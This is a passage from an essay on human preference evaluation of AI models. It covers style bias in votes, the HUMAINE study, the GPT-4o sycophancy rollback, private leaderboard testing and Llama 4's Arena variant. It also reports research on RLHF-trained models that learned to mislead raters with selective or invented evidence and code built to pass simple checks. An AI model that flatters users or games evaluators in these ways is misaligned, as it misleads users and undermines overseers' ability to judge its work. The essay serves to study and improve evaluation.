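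The largest recent analysis of this kind, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. It measures each answer's formatting, length, ease of reading, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. When bold text was the only feature in the formula, an answer with one standard deviation more of it had an estimated 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% with the other formatting features included, and to 11% with length and language as well. Adjusting for everything moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places.

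### What HUMAINE found

Prolific's HUMAINE study suggests that raters are less superficial than these results imply, though Prolific sells access to raters and so has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary people judge AI well. Raters send each message to two models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a version in which people had to exchange at least three messages with the models, and the median conversation had six turns. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the interaction went, and trust, and picked an overall winner.

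By June 2026, Prolific had collected roughly 50,000 decisive votes from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States. It used scores from language models to estimate how each quality changed an answer's odds of winning. The ratios in the table are for an answer that scored one standard deviation higher than its rival.

| Quality of the answer | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio after allowing for model strength |
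|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophantic | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Wordy | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Genuinely engaged | not given | 1.31 |
| Fits the user's situation | not given | 1.21 |
| Well hedged | not given | 0.91 |

Flattery helps an answer win votes, but achieving the user's goal helps more. Holding each model's general quality constant removes about 60% of the pooled effect of sycophancy. The higher pooled ratio suggests that the models that flattered more were also stronger in other ways. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, so their flattery would lower the pooled ratio.

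Raters were slightly less likely to prefer well-hedged answers, which express about as much confidence as the evidence warrants. The odds ratio was 0.91, which lowers an even chance of being preferred to about 48%. This is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' finding that people trust confident answers too much.

The same study found that wins on effectiveness outnumbered wins on length or flattery by about 2.5 to 1 (95% interval 2.39 to 2.60). Prolific calls these "taste wins" and "cheap wins". Random voting would have produced roughly equal numbers of each, so the ratio is good evidence that substance matters to raters.

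But the ratio leaves out most votes, and it seems to be falling. The share of contests decided by surface features rose from 6.6% to nearly 9%, while the gap between taste wins and cheap wins narrowed from about ten percentage points in mid-2025 to about six in 2026. If those contests are the cheap wins, recent taste wins make up about 15% of votes and outnumber cheap wins by only about 1.7 to 1, and the remaining three-quarters of votes are neither. Prolific attributes the change to models becoming more alike in substance, so that flattery and wordiness decide more of the close contests.

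Longer answers tended to win in Scale AI's application and on Arena, but wordier answers did not in HUMAINE, probably because the studies measured different things. Prolific reports that only about 15% of HUMAINE winners were the wordier answer. If the wordiness score were a word count, nearly every pair would have a wordier answer, and with a length effect close to zero, that answer would win about half the time. The language model that scored the conversations must therefore have rated most pairs as equally wordy, and it may have marked an answer as wordy only when it contained padding. Raters could dislike padding and still prefer longer answers that say more. Their comments fit this, since they praised the same models for depth and complained about "walls of text".

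Raters also weighed qualities other than correctness. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored at the top for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking. Prolific thinks raters found them clinical. This makes it hard to read a preference ranking as a ranking of ability, though a model that is correct but tiresome to talk to may deserve a somewhat lower preference score.

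### What HUMAINE could not predict

Prolific tried to predict each vote from the conversation and was right about 66% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Having a language model read both sides and pick a winner changed that figure by about one point, even when the model was given the rater's past reasoning. Predictions from sentence embeddings, which turn a text's meaning into a list of numbers, reached only 59%. Prolific also told a language model which answer had won, had it explain the vote, and turned the explanations into new features, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation. The explanations sounded convincing only because the model had been told the winner, and when Prolific scored the features without revealing it, they made the predictions slightly worse.

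The votes that nobody could predict may reflect real preferences that the scores don't capture, or they may come from raters who would choose differently on another day. Prolific plans to show people the same comparisons twice to find out which.

The overall impression that dominated each person's five ratings explained 65% of the variance in them. There is no reason to expect this figure to match the 66% of votes predicted correctly, since a coin toss predicts 50% of votes correctly but explains none of the variance. Prolific nevertheless thinks the similarity is probably no coincidence, because a predictor can at best recover the overall impression.

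The separate ratings still help describe how someone reached a verdict. In about 42% of votes, every rating favoured the winner, except for at most one tie. In about 41%, some ratings favoured the winner and the others were ties. In the remaining 17%, at least one rating went against the overall choice, as when someone preferred one model but trusted the other more. These voters were also slightly less keen to use the winner again, at 4.27 out of 5 compared with 4.52 for the clear-cut votes. A win rate counts all these votes equally.

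Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in people's judgments. Groups can still produce different rankings, because many models are rated so closely that a slight shift in taste changes their order. In the earlier study by Petrova and colleagues, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Such differences could matter to a company choosing a model for a particular group of customers.

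### The taste board

Prolific used its scores to build a second ranking, the "taste board", which estimates each model's strength after removing the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. It correlates with the ordinary ranking at 0.99. If that is a rank correlation, the typical model moved by only about two places. Three Gemini models followed by Claude Fable 5 took the top four places on both. GPT-5.2 Chat rose from tenth to seventh, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. Prolific calls the board experimental and warns against reading the shifts as precise.

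Prolific says the change was small because models relying on flattery were already near the bottom. The small size of the effects is probably part of the reason too. An odds ratio of 1.12 corresponds to about 20 points on Arena's scale, and only for a model whose answers are on average a full standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival's. Most models probably differ by less.

Adjusting for style can still matter, despite this small change. The rank correlation between the ordinary French ranking and the fully adjusted one was 0.915, which implies a typical move of about 14 places. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for features that software can count, such as length and bold text, which vary a great deal between models. Prolific adjusted for qualities that a language model had to judge, and noise in those judgments would make the estimated effects of those qualities, and so the adjustments,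 too small. Because the two studies covered different features and different voters, neither result can substitute for the other.

### When length and structure are part of quality

The main objection to all these adjustments is that an answer can be better because it is longer or better organised. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a guide to renting a flat is more useful if it covers the deposit. Style control attributes the votes that such answers win to style, so it can remove credit for quality as well as for presentation. LMSYS acknowledged this, giving the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning.

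The votes in the worked example could also arise without any bias toward length. A may write short answers mainly on subjects it knows little about, and win only 40% of those votes because the answers are poor. In that case padding them would not win more votes, 60% is the correct measure of how A compares with B on these requests, and 53% is too low. The 1,000 votes are the same under either explanation, so no calculation on them can settle which is right. Deliberately changing the length of answers, as Yang and colleagues did with legal memos, can help but may also change their quality.

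Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with independent benchmarks and found no sign that the adjusted rankings measured ability better than the unadjusted ones. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side. A model that ranks high on both is a safe choice. If a model ranks high only on the unadjusted list, someone should read its answers to decide whether the extra length is useful.

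HUMAINE's measure of substance has a similar problem, because Petrova and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1, to score it. Zhang and colleagues had found that GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred bold text when the content was identical. If GPT-4.1 gives neatly formatted answers higher marks for achieving the user's goal, then some wins for formatting count as wins for substance, and the ratio of 2.5 to 1 is too high. Prolific tried to avoid circularity by scoring qualities other than those participants had rated. This keeps the raters' opinions from defining substance, but it doesn't remove any bias in the scoring model. Prolific could test for that bias by having people who know the subject score a sample of the conversations with the formatting removed.

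The objection is strongest for fiction, where style is much of what readers are judging. In the French votes, one standard deviation more vocabulary variety went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger effect than bold text had. Adjusting for this when comparing stories would remove credit for choosing words well. Length can matter in the same way, since cutting the playground memory from Tom's story would make the story worse.

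Weights estimated from ordinary chat may also be wrong for other kinds of request. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it studied those effects. Stories may well differ from chat at least as much, since a bulleted list that helps a travel plan would hurt most short stories. Evaluators of fiction can avoid much of the problem by asking for plain text of a particular length and rejecting outputs that don't comply.

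## What happens when ratings become the target

Adjusting a ranking for style uses votes to measure existing models. Developers also use votes to shape the next model, either by training on the votes or by choosing between finished versions based on them. A bias that moves a ranking by a few points can then change the models themselves, because every round pushes in the same direction. The economist Charles Goodhart observed the general problem, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

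### How training enlarges a small bias

When a developer trains a reward model on votes, a preference that many raters share slightly raises the score of every answer with the pleasing feature. The language model then learns to produce more of those answers, and the penalty for straying from its original behaviour limits how far it goes. In theory, the best balance between reward and penalty is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

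where $y$ is a possible answer, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A small $\lambda$ lets the model move a long way.

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers flatter the user and are otherwise as good as the rest. This share and the values of $\lambda$ used here are invented. Prolific's odds ratio of 1.12 for flattery corresponds to an extra reward of ln 1.12, or 0.113. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{1.13}$, or about 3.1, which raises the share of flattering answers to 26%. Harder training raises it to 52% with $\lambda = 0.05$ and to 97% with $\lambda = 0.02$. A preference that raises an answer's chance of winning a single vote from 50% to 53% can therefore make nearly all of a model's answers flattering if the developer trains hard enough.

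Flattery can raise an answer's ratings when the answer is otherwise as useful, but Prolific's estimates imply that this advantage disappears if the answer is about half a standard deviation less effective at achieving the user's goal. Training on ratings is therefore likely to increase flattery most where raters can't tell that an answer is less useful, as in comments on a poem or an opinion.

### Choosing the best of ten

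A developer can get a similar result without training on votes. Suppose it has ten versions of a model and publishes the one that voters like best. The following numbers are all invented and use Arena's point scale. The versions' quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Pleasing features, such as flattery and bold text, vary by 20 points, because late versions of one model may differ more in manner than in ability. Random error in the votes also varies by 20 points. If the three are independent, the measured scores have a standard deviation of

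$$\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2 + 20^2} = 30$$

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring version scores about 46 points more than the average one. Each component contributes to that gap in proportion to its variance. Quality accounts for about 5 of the 46 points, and pleasing features and luck account for about 20.5 each.

More votes would remove the luck, but they would also make the developer better at picking the most pleasing version. With no random error, the winner's lead would be 34 points, of which 7 would come from quality. If the developer built each new set of ten versions from the last winner, five rounds with the original amount of error would add about 26 points of quality and 103 points of pleasing features.

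Choosing by votes works well when the versions differ mainly in quality. If quality varied by 20 points and pleasing features by 10, the winner would gain about four times as much from quality as from pleasing features.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used ratings both as a training target and as a measure of quality when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model affirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

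OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the increase in sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable answers.

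OpenAI then tested the new model before releasing it. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They weren't explicitly checking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it that could affect a launch. The company released the model based on the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns.

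OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, April 28, it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

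The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied on the same kind of signal as the training. If users reward agreeable answers with a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will also do well in a test that counts them. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts added information missing from the test results.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. The company changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison without the new thumbs signal. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, still found the explanation plausible. He argued that training with several rewards tends to raise whichever one is easiest to raise, and that a reward based on thumbs was probably too easy. He also quoted OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks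 sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and rates the answer.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial and publish known limitations with each update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction may not be enough, because in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to an affirming AI felt increasingly understood by it, so their long-term ratings would also have favoured it.

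According to The Decoder's summary of a later New York Times investigation, the update, which OpenAI's staff called "HH", won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that the update was too sycophantic, but management approved it to improve engagement. Lambert had argued soon after the rollback that the episode was a training and evaluation error, and that people who train model behaviour at AI companies were not thinking about retention. Both accounts may be right, since trainers could have been trying to make a pleasant assistant while managers watched how often users returned.

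On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention, child safety and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October, eight states filed separate lawsuits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Many of the claims resemble those that states had brought against Meta over social media. Subpoenas and complaints are not legal findings, but these could bring out internal test results that would show what the A/B tests measured.

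Collecting ratings doesn't inevitably produce a sycophantic model. Prolific found that newer models in its HUMAINE study are no more sycophantic than older ones, which suggests that developers can counter the pressure toward sycophancy when they look for it.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Leaderboards give developers another reason to choose models by votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025 and that Google had tested 10 between January and March, but it found no private models from academic laboratories. A company could choose to publish only its best result, so each variant gave it another chance at a high score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose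 models compete on Arena, and the study grew out of their suspicion that Arena showed Cohere's models too rarely.

To test how much a second attempt can help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, each strong on different benchmarks. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

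Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected statistical error, since each had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer can exploit random error by publishing the higher score. The gain here was about 8 points, half the gap between the copies, because a single entry would on average have scored halfway between them.

The two sides disagreed more about larger numbers of variants. The paper's simulations are inconsistent, showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that such gains depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. A rough calculation of the effect of luck alone supports Arena's figure.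 After 3,000 votes, the random error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would appear about 14 points too strong.

New votes remove only the part of the winner's lead that came from luck, though. In the invented example with ten versions, they would reduce the lead from 46 points to about 26, of which 20.5 would still come from features that please voters. Arena's argument that any substantial gain must reflect a substantially better model holds only if whatever voters like counts as better.

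The two sides also disputed whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena said it had published its policy in March 2024, let every developer test as many variants as capacity allowed, and helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Equal access would make the contest fairer, but if every developer used it, they would all be selecting models to suit voters' tastes.

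Developers may also gain by training on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of text. As the share from Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would respond the same way. The experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at one test without getting much better in general.

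Arena has since tightened its rules. A privately tested model now keeps a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes after its release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026. Arena still reports private results only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to a few private variants at a time, perhaps three.

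### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that Meta had not released the version on Arena, which was an experimental one optimised for conversation (Heise, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). LMArena said in a statement, reprinted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

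LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. The battles show that real people chose the experimental model's answers, so its high score did reflect what voters liked, but it was misleading about the model that people could download.

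For models that it ranks before their public release, Arena now requires developers to submit the version they will release. This rule can solve only the problem of mislabelling. If Meta had released the experimental version it submitted, the score would have described the public model, but voters would still have rewarded long answers full of emoticons. LMArena's later adjustment for emotional tone and style lowered that version's rank, but such adjustments work only for features that someone has thought to measure.

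### Training that makes errors harder to see

Training on ratings can also make raters less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, using questions about long passages and programming problems. They asked people with limited time to judge whether the answers the models gave before and after training were correct, and checked the answers against known solutions.

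Training models on human ratings made people more likely to approve the models' answers but didn't make the answers correct more often. People became more likely to accept wrong answers. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple checks a person was likely to try. Nobody had told the models to mislead people, but misleading answers earned approval, so training made them more common.

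If a model makes ten kinds of mistake and raters notice eight, training on their votes teaches it to avoid those eight. Only the two kinds that raters miss remain, so people who caught most errors before training catch none afterward. An evaluator who checked the raters against experts before training would therefore have too much confidence in their later votes.

The models in these experiments are old, and people with more time or better tools would catch more errors. But the basic risk comes from rewarding approval instead of correctness, so it doesn't depend on the model's age. Researchers can't easily repeat the test with stories, which have no correct answers to check against.

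### Poems that rhyme when told not to

Selecting for what pleases most people could also narrow the range of what models write. Heuser's study of AI poetry measured this with rhyme, which software can detect fairly reliably. He gave nine models 22 requests, some asking for rhyme, some forbidding it and some not mentioning it, and collected 15,018 poems. He compared these with poems by people, sampling 1,000 by poets born in each half-century. A poem counted as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed.

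| Poems | Share that rhymed |
|---|---|
| By people, before the late nineteenth century | 84–91% |
| By people, late nineteenth century | 70% |
| By people, early twentieth century | 14% |
| By people, postwar | 4% |
| By AI, with no instruction about rhyme | 93–99%, depending on the model |
| By AI, told not to rhyme | 53% on average |

The models rhymed more often than the poets of any period. Even when told not to rhyme, Gemini Pro rhymed 88% of the time and the Claude models 50%. Rhyming by default may be reasonable, since people who ask a chatbot for a poem often want verse for a birthday card rather than a literary magazine. Rhyming when told not to is harder to defend, because the user has said what they want.

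Heuser also tested whether the models had learned from too many rhymed poems. He checked which poems in several historical and well-known collections probably appeared in training data, and found that those poems rhymed no more often than the others. This is reasonable evidence about published poetry, but it leaves out song lyrics, greetings cards and amateur verse, which may contain most of the rhyme on the internet.

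In a more direct test, Heuser gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 the first five lines of existing poems and asked for the rest. The base model had only learned to predict text, while the instruct model had been trained further to follow requests. When the poem was by a postwar poet, the base model rhymed about 10% of the time and the instruct model about 60%. The base model could therefore continue modern verse without much rhyme, and the later training made its verse more conventional.

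### Images trained towards one taste

In *Position* (2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues argue that training image models towards one shared idea of beauty narrows what artists can make with them. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary picture captions to request deliberately unattractive effects, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. They then had image models make pictures from both the original and rewritten captions, and reward models judge which picture better fitted the rewritten one.

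HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, agreed with the reference judgments only 38% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. BLIP, an older model that matches images to descriptions and was not trained on preferences, agreed 96.5% of the time. The reference judgments came from another AI model, but they agreed well with human ratings. HPSv3 evidently gave higher scores to conventionally attractive pictures even when the user had asked for the opposite.

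The image generators showed a similar effect. DanceFlux is the image model Flux Dev with further training, partly on an earlier version of the same kind of reward. About 64% of the time, its picture for the unusual request fitted that request no better than its picture for the plain caption did. Guo and colleagues found that two of three generators tuned for general appeal followed unusual requests reliably less often than their starting models. The third showed no reliable difference in success rate, although its pictures became more conventionally attractive.

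The researchers also had reward models score famous paintings. HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive AI images often score between 10 and 15. This is weaker evidence because the reward models were trained mostly on photographs and AI images, so a low score for an expressionist painting may reflect how few such paintings were in the training data. But a developer who used these scores in training would still discourage such images.

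A company could argue that a model should produce attractive pictures by default because most users want them. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably have a default, but they think the model should depart from it when a user asks for something else. Google's Nano Banana followed the unusual requests well and also made high-quality conventional pictures. Flux Krea, whose developers tuned it to their own team's taste instead of a general average, did best among the Flux models.

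### How much of this comes from preference training?

Pretraining, supervised training on curated examples and preference training could each make a model's writing more uniform. Comparing a base model with a finished one separates the effect of pretraining from that of the later stages, but doesn't show how much supervised training and preference training each contributed.

In the largest recent comparison, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base and finished models the same openings from human-written essays, news articles, stories and other texts, and kept only continuations similar in length to the human ones. The AI-writing detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

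Part of the gap came from the instructions, which differed between base and finished models. When the researchers gave both the same plain text in three model families, Pangram's detection rate was still much higher for the finished models, by about 31 percentage points in the narrowest case. However, detectors measure how recognisable a text is, not how varied or good it is. They are probably trained mainly on the output of finished chatbots, which would make base models harder for them to recognise.

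Anand and colleagues also found a way to reduce the style in a finished model. They calculated the difference between the average internal activity of the base and finished models as each wrote, then removed that component from the finished model's activity as it wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of the eleven models. In one story about a family of clouds, the ordinary version began "The storm was upon us" and described wind whispering secrets. The altered version began "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it."

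The later training also has clear benefits. An LLM judge preferred the finished models' writing to the base models' in 94% of comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance, counting ties as half. A small check with human ratings also favored the finished models. Removing the AI-like component made some texts plainer and others ungrammatical, so the same training had both improved the writing and made it more uniform.

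The researchers repeated the removal at successive stages of training. In the Llama and Tulu family, it reduced Pangram's detection of stories by 56 percentage points after supervised training but did not reduce it after preference training. They interpret this as evidence that the curated examples introduced the most stable part of the style. But the experiment measures how much of the style their method can remove at each stage, which may differ from how much that stage adds. Pangram still flagged 99% of the final Tulu model's texts, so the style remained. In another family, OLMo, the method removed little from the stories at any stage.

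Training on curated examples can also move a model's style away from the one preference training produces. Pangram rarely flagged text from the copies of GPT-4o that Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon trained on individual authors' books as AI-generated. GPT-4o had already gone through preference training, so the effects of that training on style were not permanent.

Training on examples is also not fully separate from training on votes. OpenAI says that the examples in its supervised training come from humans or from existing models. If those models learned from votes, their examples reflect the voters' tastes. The people who write or select the other examples may like the same tidy, encouraging prose as the raters.

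The evidence that preference training causes a problem is strongest for persuasive wrong answers and for images, where researchers compared models before and after training on approval or appeal. Preference training is a plausible cause of the problem with the GPT-4o update, but that update also included other changes. For rhyme and AI-like prose, the evidence shows that training after pretraining matters a great deal, but not which part of that training is responsible.

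A controlled experiment could test whether training on preference votes makes a model's fiction less varied. Researchers would train three copies of one base model on the same curated examples. The first copy would get no further training, the second would also train on general readers' votes, and the third would also train on novelists' votes. All three would then write many stories from the same requests. If the second copy's plots and endings were much more alike than the first's, the votes would be the cause. If the third copy kept more variety than the second, the choice of voters would matter.

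## How to check that the preferred output is the better one

If a developer trains or selects models using votes, collecting more votes of the same kind can't show whether the models improved. Evaluators can build independent checks into a preference test from the start, beginning with the cheapest. OpenAI's expert testers provided one such check for the GPT-4o update.

### Pairs with a known winner

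A planted pair is a comparison in which the evaluator already knows which output is better, mixed in with the real comparisons. Rigg's poetry test, with its parodies of Byron, consisted entirely of such pairs. The simplest way to make one for fiction is to damage a finished story. An evaluator could put the paragraphs of Tom's story in the wrong order, or add a sentence after the playground memory explaining that Tom feels guilty. Votes on these pairs don't count towards the result, but they show whether raters notice these kinds of faults.

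An evaluator can detect raters who aren't reading by including pairs in which one story is obviously damaged. Someone who clicks at random picks the intact story half the time, so if 6% of readers choose a story with scrambled paragraphs, roughly 12% are probably guessing. To remove individual guessers, the evaluator needs more of these pairs per person. A random clicker gets at least eight out of ten right only 5% of the time, while a reader who spots the damage 95% of the time gets at least eight right 99% of the time.

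When the damage is subtle, a reader may read both versions closely and still prefer the one that explains Tom's guilt, because they like explanations. If the evaluator excludes such readers, the rest will agree with the evaluator more often, and their votes will look more valid than they are. It is better to keep these readers and publish the share who chose the damaged version.

Evaluators can also include pairs in which neither output is better. For example, they might add 80 words of needless description to a story and show readers both versions. If readers choose the longer version 60% of the time, length alone raised its share of votes in this test by about ten percentage points over an even split. A statistical adjustment has to estimate this effect from votes on answers that differ in many ways at once.

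It is hard to establish which output is better. Yang and colleagues considered using agreement between raters as the standard for legal work, but raters can agree because they all respond to the same superficial feature. They also considered court outcomes, but a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic. They therefore used instructions to create the differences in quality, after also trying models of different sizes and giving a model more or less time to think.

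Which story in a planted pair is better is a matter of opinion. An evaluator could ask five writers to judge each pair independently and keep only the pairs on which they all agree, but those will tend to be the easiest ones. Differences between two strong models are usually subtler, so raters can pass every planted test and still miss what separates the models. Failing on planted pairs is therefore much stronger evidence that a test is bad than passing is that it is good. The check is cheap, since planting one pair in ten adds about 11% to the number of votes the evaluator has to buy.

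### A few experts on the same pairs

An expert panel can catch faults that take knowledge or practice to see, such as a legal clause that a court would not enforce or a narrator whose voice slips. The experts should judge the same pairs of outputs as the general readers, because otherwise a difference in the votes could come from either the readers or the texts.

Expert time is expensive. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at about $48,500, or about $16 for each of roughly 3,000 judgments, counting lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour and the others at $125. Fiction takes longer to read. In one of the datasets that *The Reader is the Metric* combined, six literary experts each judged 120 film synopses of about 600 words. At 250 words a minute, each expert needed nearly five hours to read those 72,000 words, before any scoring. Together, the six experts provided an average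 of four judgments per synopsis.

The evaluator should first give the experts a random sample of the pairs. Sending only the pairs on which general readers were split would save money, but the experts' win rate on those pairs can't be compared with the general readers' win rate on all pairs. Split pairs are still useful to read, and the evaluator should report any extra ones separately.

The panel's members may share a taste they learned in training or a dislike of AI-sounding text, as Chakrabarty's experts might have. Using a panel also gives the evaluator two results to choose between, and an evaluator who has seen both can easily find reasons to trust the group with the more convenient answer. The evaluator should therefore write down, before anyone votes, which group's judgment will decide the question.

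### Voting again after two weeks

Hume expected florid beauty to please at first and then grow tiresome, which suggests asking the same readers to reread both stories later and vote again. But people tend to like things more just because they have seen them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. When the psychologist James Cutting repeatedly showed students some rarely reproduced Impressionist paintings, they lost the usual preference for the better-known ones. If rereading makes people like any story more, the second vote would measure little except familiarity.

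In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), the philosopher Aaron Meskin and colleagues tested whether a painting's quality affects how repeated exposure changes people's liking for it. They showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American known for glowing cottages, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais, some more often than others. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their liking for the Millais paintings did not reliably drop with exposure. Meskin and colleagues concluded that quality does affect how exposure changes liking.

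This result gives some support to the idea that time exposes empty work, but it comes from one experiment on brief views of paintings by two artists. The researchers decided in advance which artist was bad, and people might tire of bright, simple pictures faster whether or not the pictures are bad. The result may not carry over to stories, and experiments on AI writing have mostly taken a single vote in a single sitting.

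An evaluator who asks readers to compare the same stories a second time should swap the sides on which the stories appear and shouldn't remind readers of their first choice. Some will remember it anyway and repeat it to be consistent, which makes the change in preference look smaller than it is. Others won't come back. If 450 of 600 return, the evaluator should compare their second votes with the first votes of those 450 only, because the people who left may have had different tastes. The check costs at least as much as the original test, and the result arrives weeks later.

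A second vote isn't necessarily more accurate than the first. A joke or a story with a twist has its main effect on the first reading, so it would be unfair to mark it down for being less surprising the second time. Asking for a second vote makes most sense for writing that people might want to keep.

### What people do with the output afterwards

Someone who rates advice immediately can't know whether it will work. Hindsight feedback is a rating given after the person has seen how things turned out. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton University studied it in *RLHS* (2025) with chatbots that advise customers. An immediate rating depends on how the customer expects things to turn out, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making the customer more optimistic, for instance by suggesting that a product has a feature it lacks.

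Liang and colleagues compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. In an online study with real people, the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback was better at helping them reach their goals, and they were more satisfied with it. The method depends on how accurate the simulated outcomes are, but it is practical because developers don't have to wait months for real ones. It seems hard to apply to a short story, which has no consequence comparable to buying the wrong television.

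Evaluators can use readers' behaviour as a proxy for an output's consequences. For a novel, they could count how many readers reach the last chapter. Nearly everyone finishes a very short story, so it would be more useful to count how many readers send it to a friend or ask for another by the same author. Behaviour can also contradict ratings. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers rated a story lower when it had an AI label, but spent as much time and money on finishing it.

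For a tool that helps novelists, the evaluator could measure how much of the suggested text remains in the manuscript a month later. But this measure could score a sentence the novelist kept because it was too ordinary to bother changing above a strange one she deleted after it gave her the idea for a better scene.

Companies already collect a good deal of evidence about user behaviour. It has the same weakness as votes when used alone, because people return to things that flatter them as well as things that help them. According to the New York Times investigation, the GPT-4o update won its tests because users came back more often. An evaluator should therefore measure something that would be hard to achieve by pleasing people, such as whether the user's problem was solved, rather than count visits.

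### Grading against a working standard

All these checks compare outputs with one another or test whether a preference lasts. They can't show whether the preferred output is good enough to use. Someone who does the work for a living has to judge that by grading the output as they would a colleague's work.

The research group Epoch AI has tried this on its own staff's jobs. In an early attempt, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result in practice. An AI agent asked to move an article from Google Docs to two websites failed because it transferred only some of the article to one of them and made a mess of the footnotes. In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

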